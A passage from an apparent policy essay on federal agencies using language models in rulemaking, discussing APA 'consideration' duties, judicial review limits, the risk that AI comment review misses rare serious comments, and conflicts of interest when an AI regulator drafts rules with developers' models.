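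They argue that the APA requires officials to do the reasoning themselves. The Act lets an agency adopt a rule only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented", and they don't think an official who approves a machine's answer without reading it has considered that matter. They also compare language models to the mathematical models that agencies have long used. Courts expect an agency to explain a mathematical model's assumptions and defend its methods, so they say an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it chose the model, what it asked and how it checked the answers.

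The argument about consideration is persuasive, but a requirement based on it would be hard to enforce. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. If an official signs a well-reasoned explanation, a judge may never learn who or what wrote it. Skerry describes a lawsuit by a student advocacy group to make the Education Department disclose how it uses AI in rulemaking.

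The main danger in using AI to review comments is that it will overlook an important one. Suppose the precursor rule attracts 20,000 comments, of which 20 raise a serious problem. Staff could check the tool by reading 500 at random, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. The sample would show how well the tool separates supporters from opponents, but it would contain on average only half a serious comment, too few to test whether the tool finds them. An agency can lose a case over a single unanswered comment, as *Ohio v. EPA* shows. Officials should therefore read every substantial technical submission themselves and use AI mainly to group the short ones and point out anything they missed.

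An AI regulator has another reason to be cautious about drafting rules with AI, because it regulates the companies that make the best drafting tools. If the department used Gemini to write a rule that binds Google, Google's rivals would suspect bias even if there was none. The department could compare drafts from several developers' models and publish the instructions it gave each one. It should never put the secret test tasks into a model that runs on a developer's computers.
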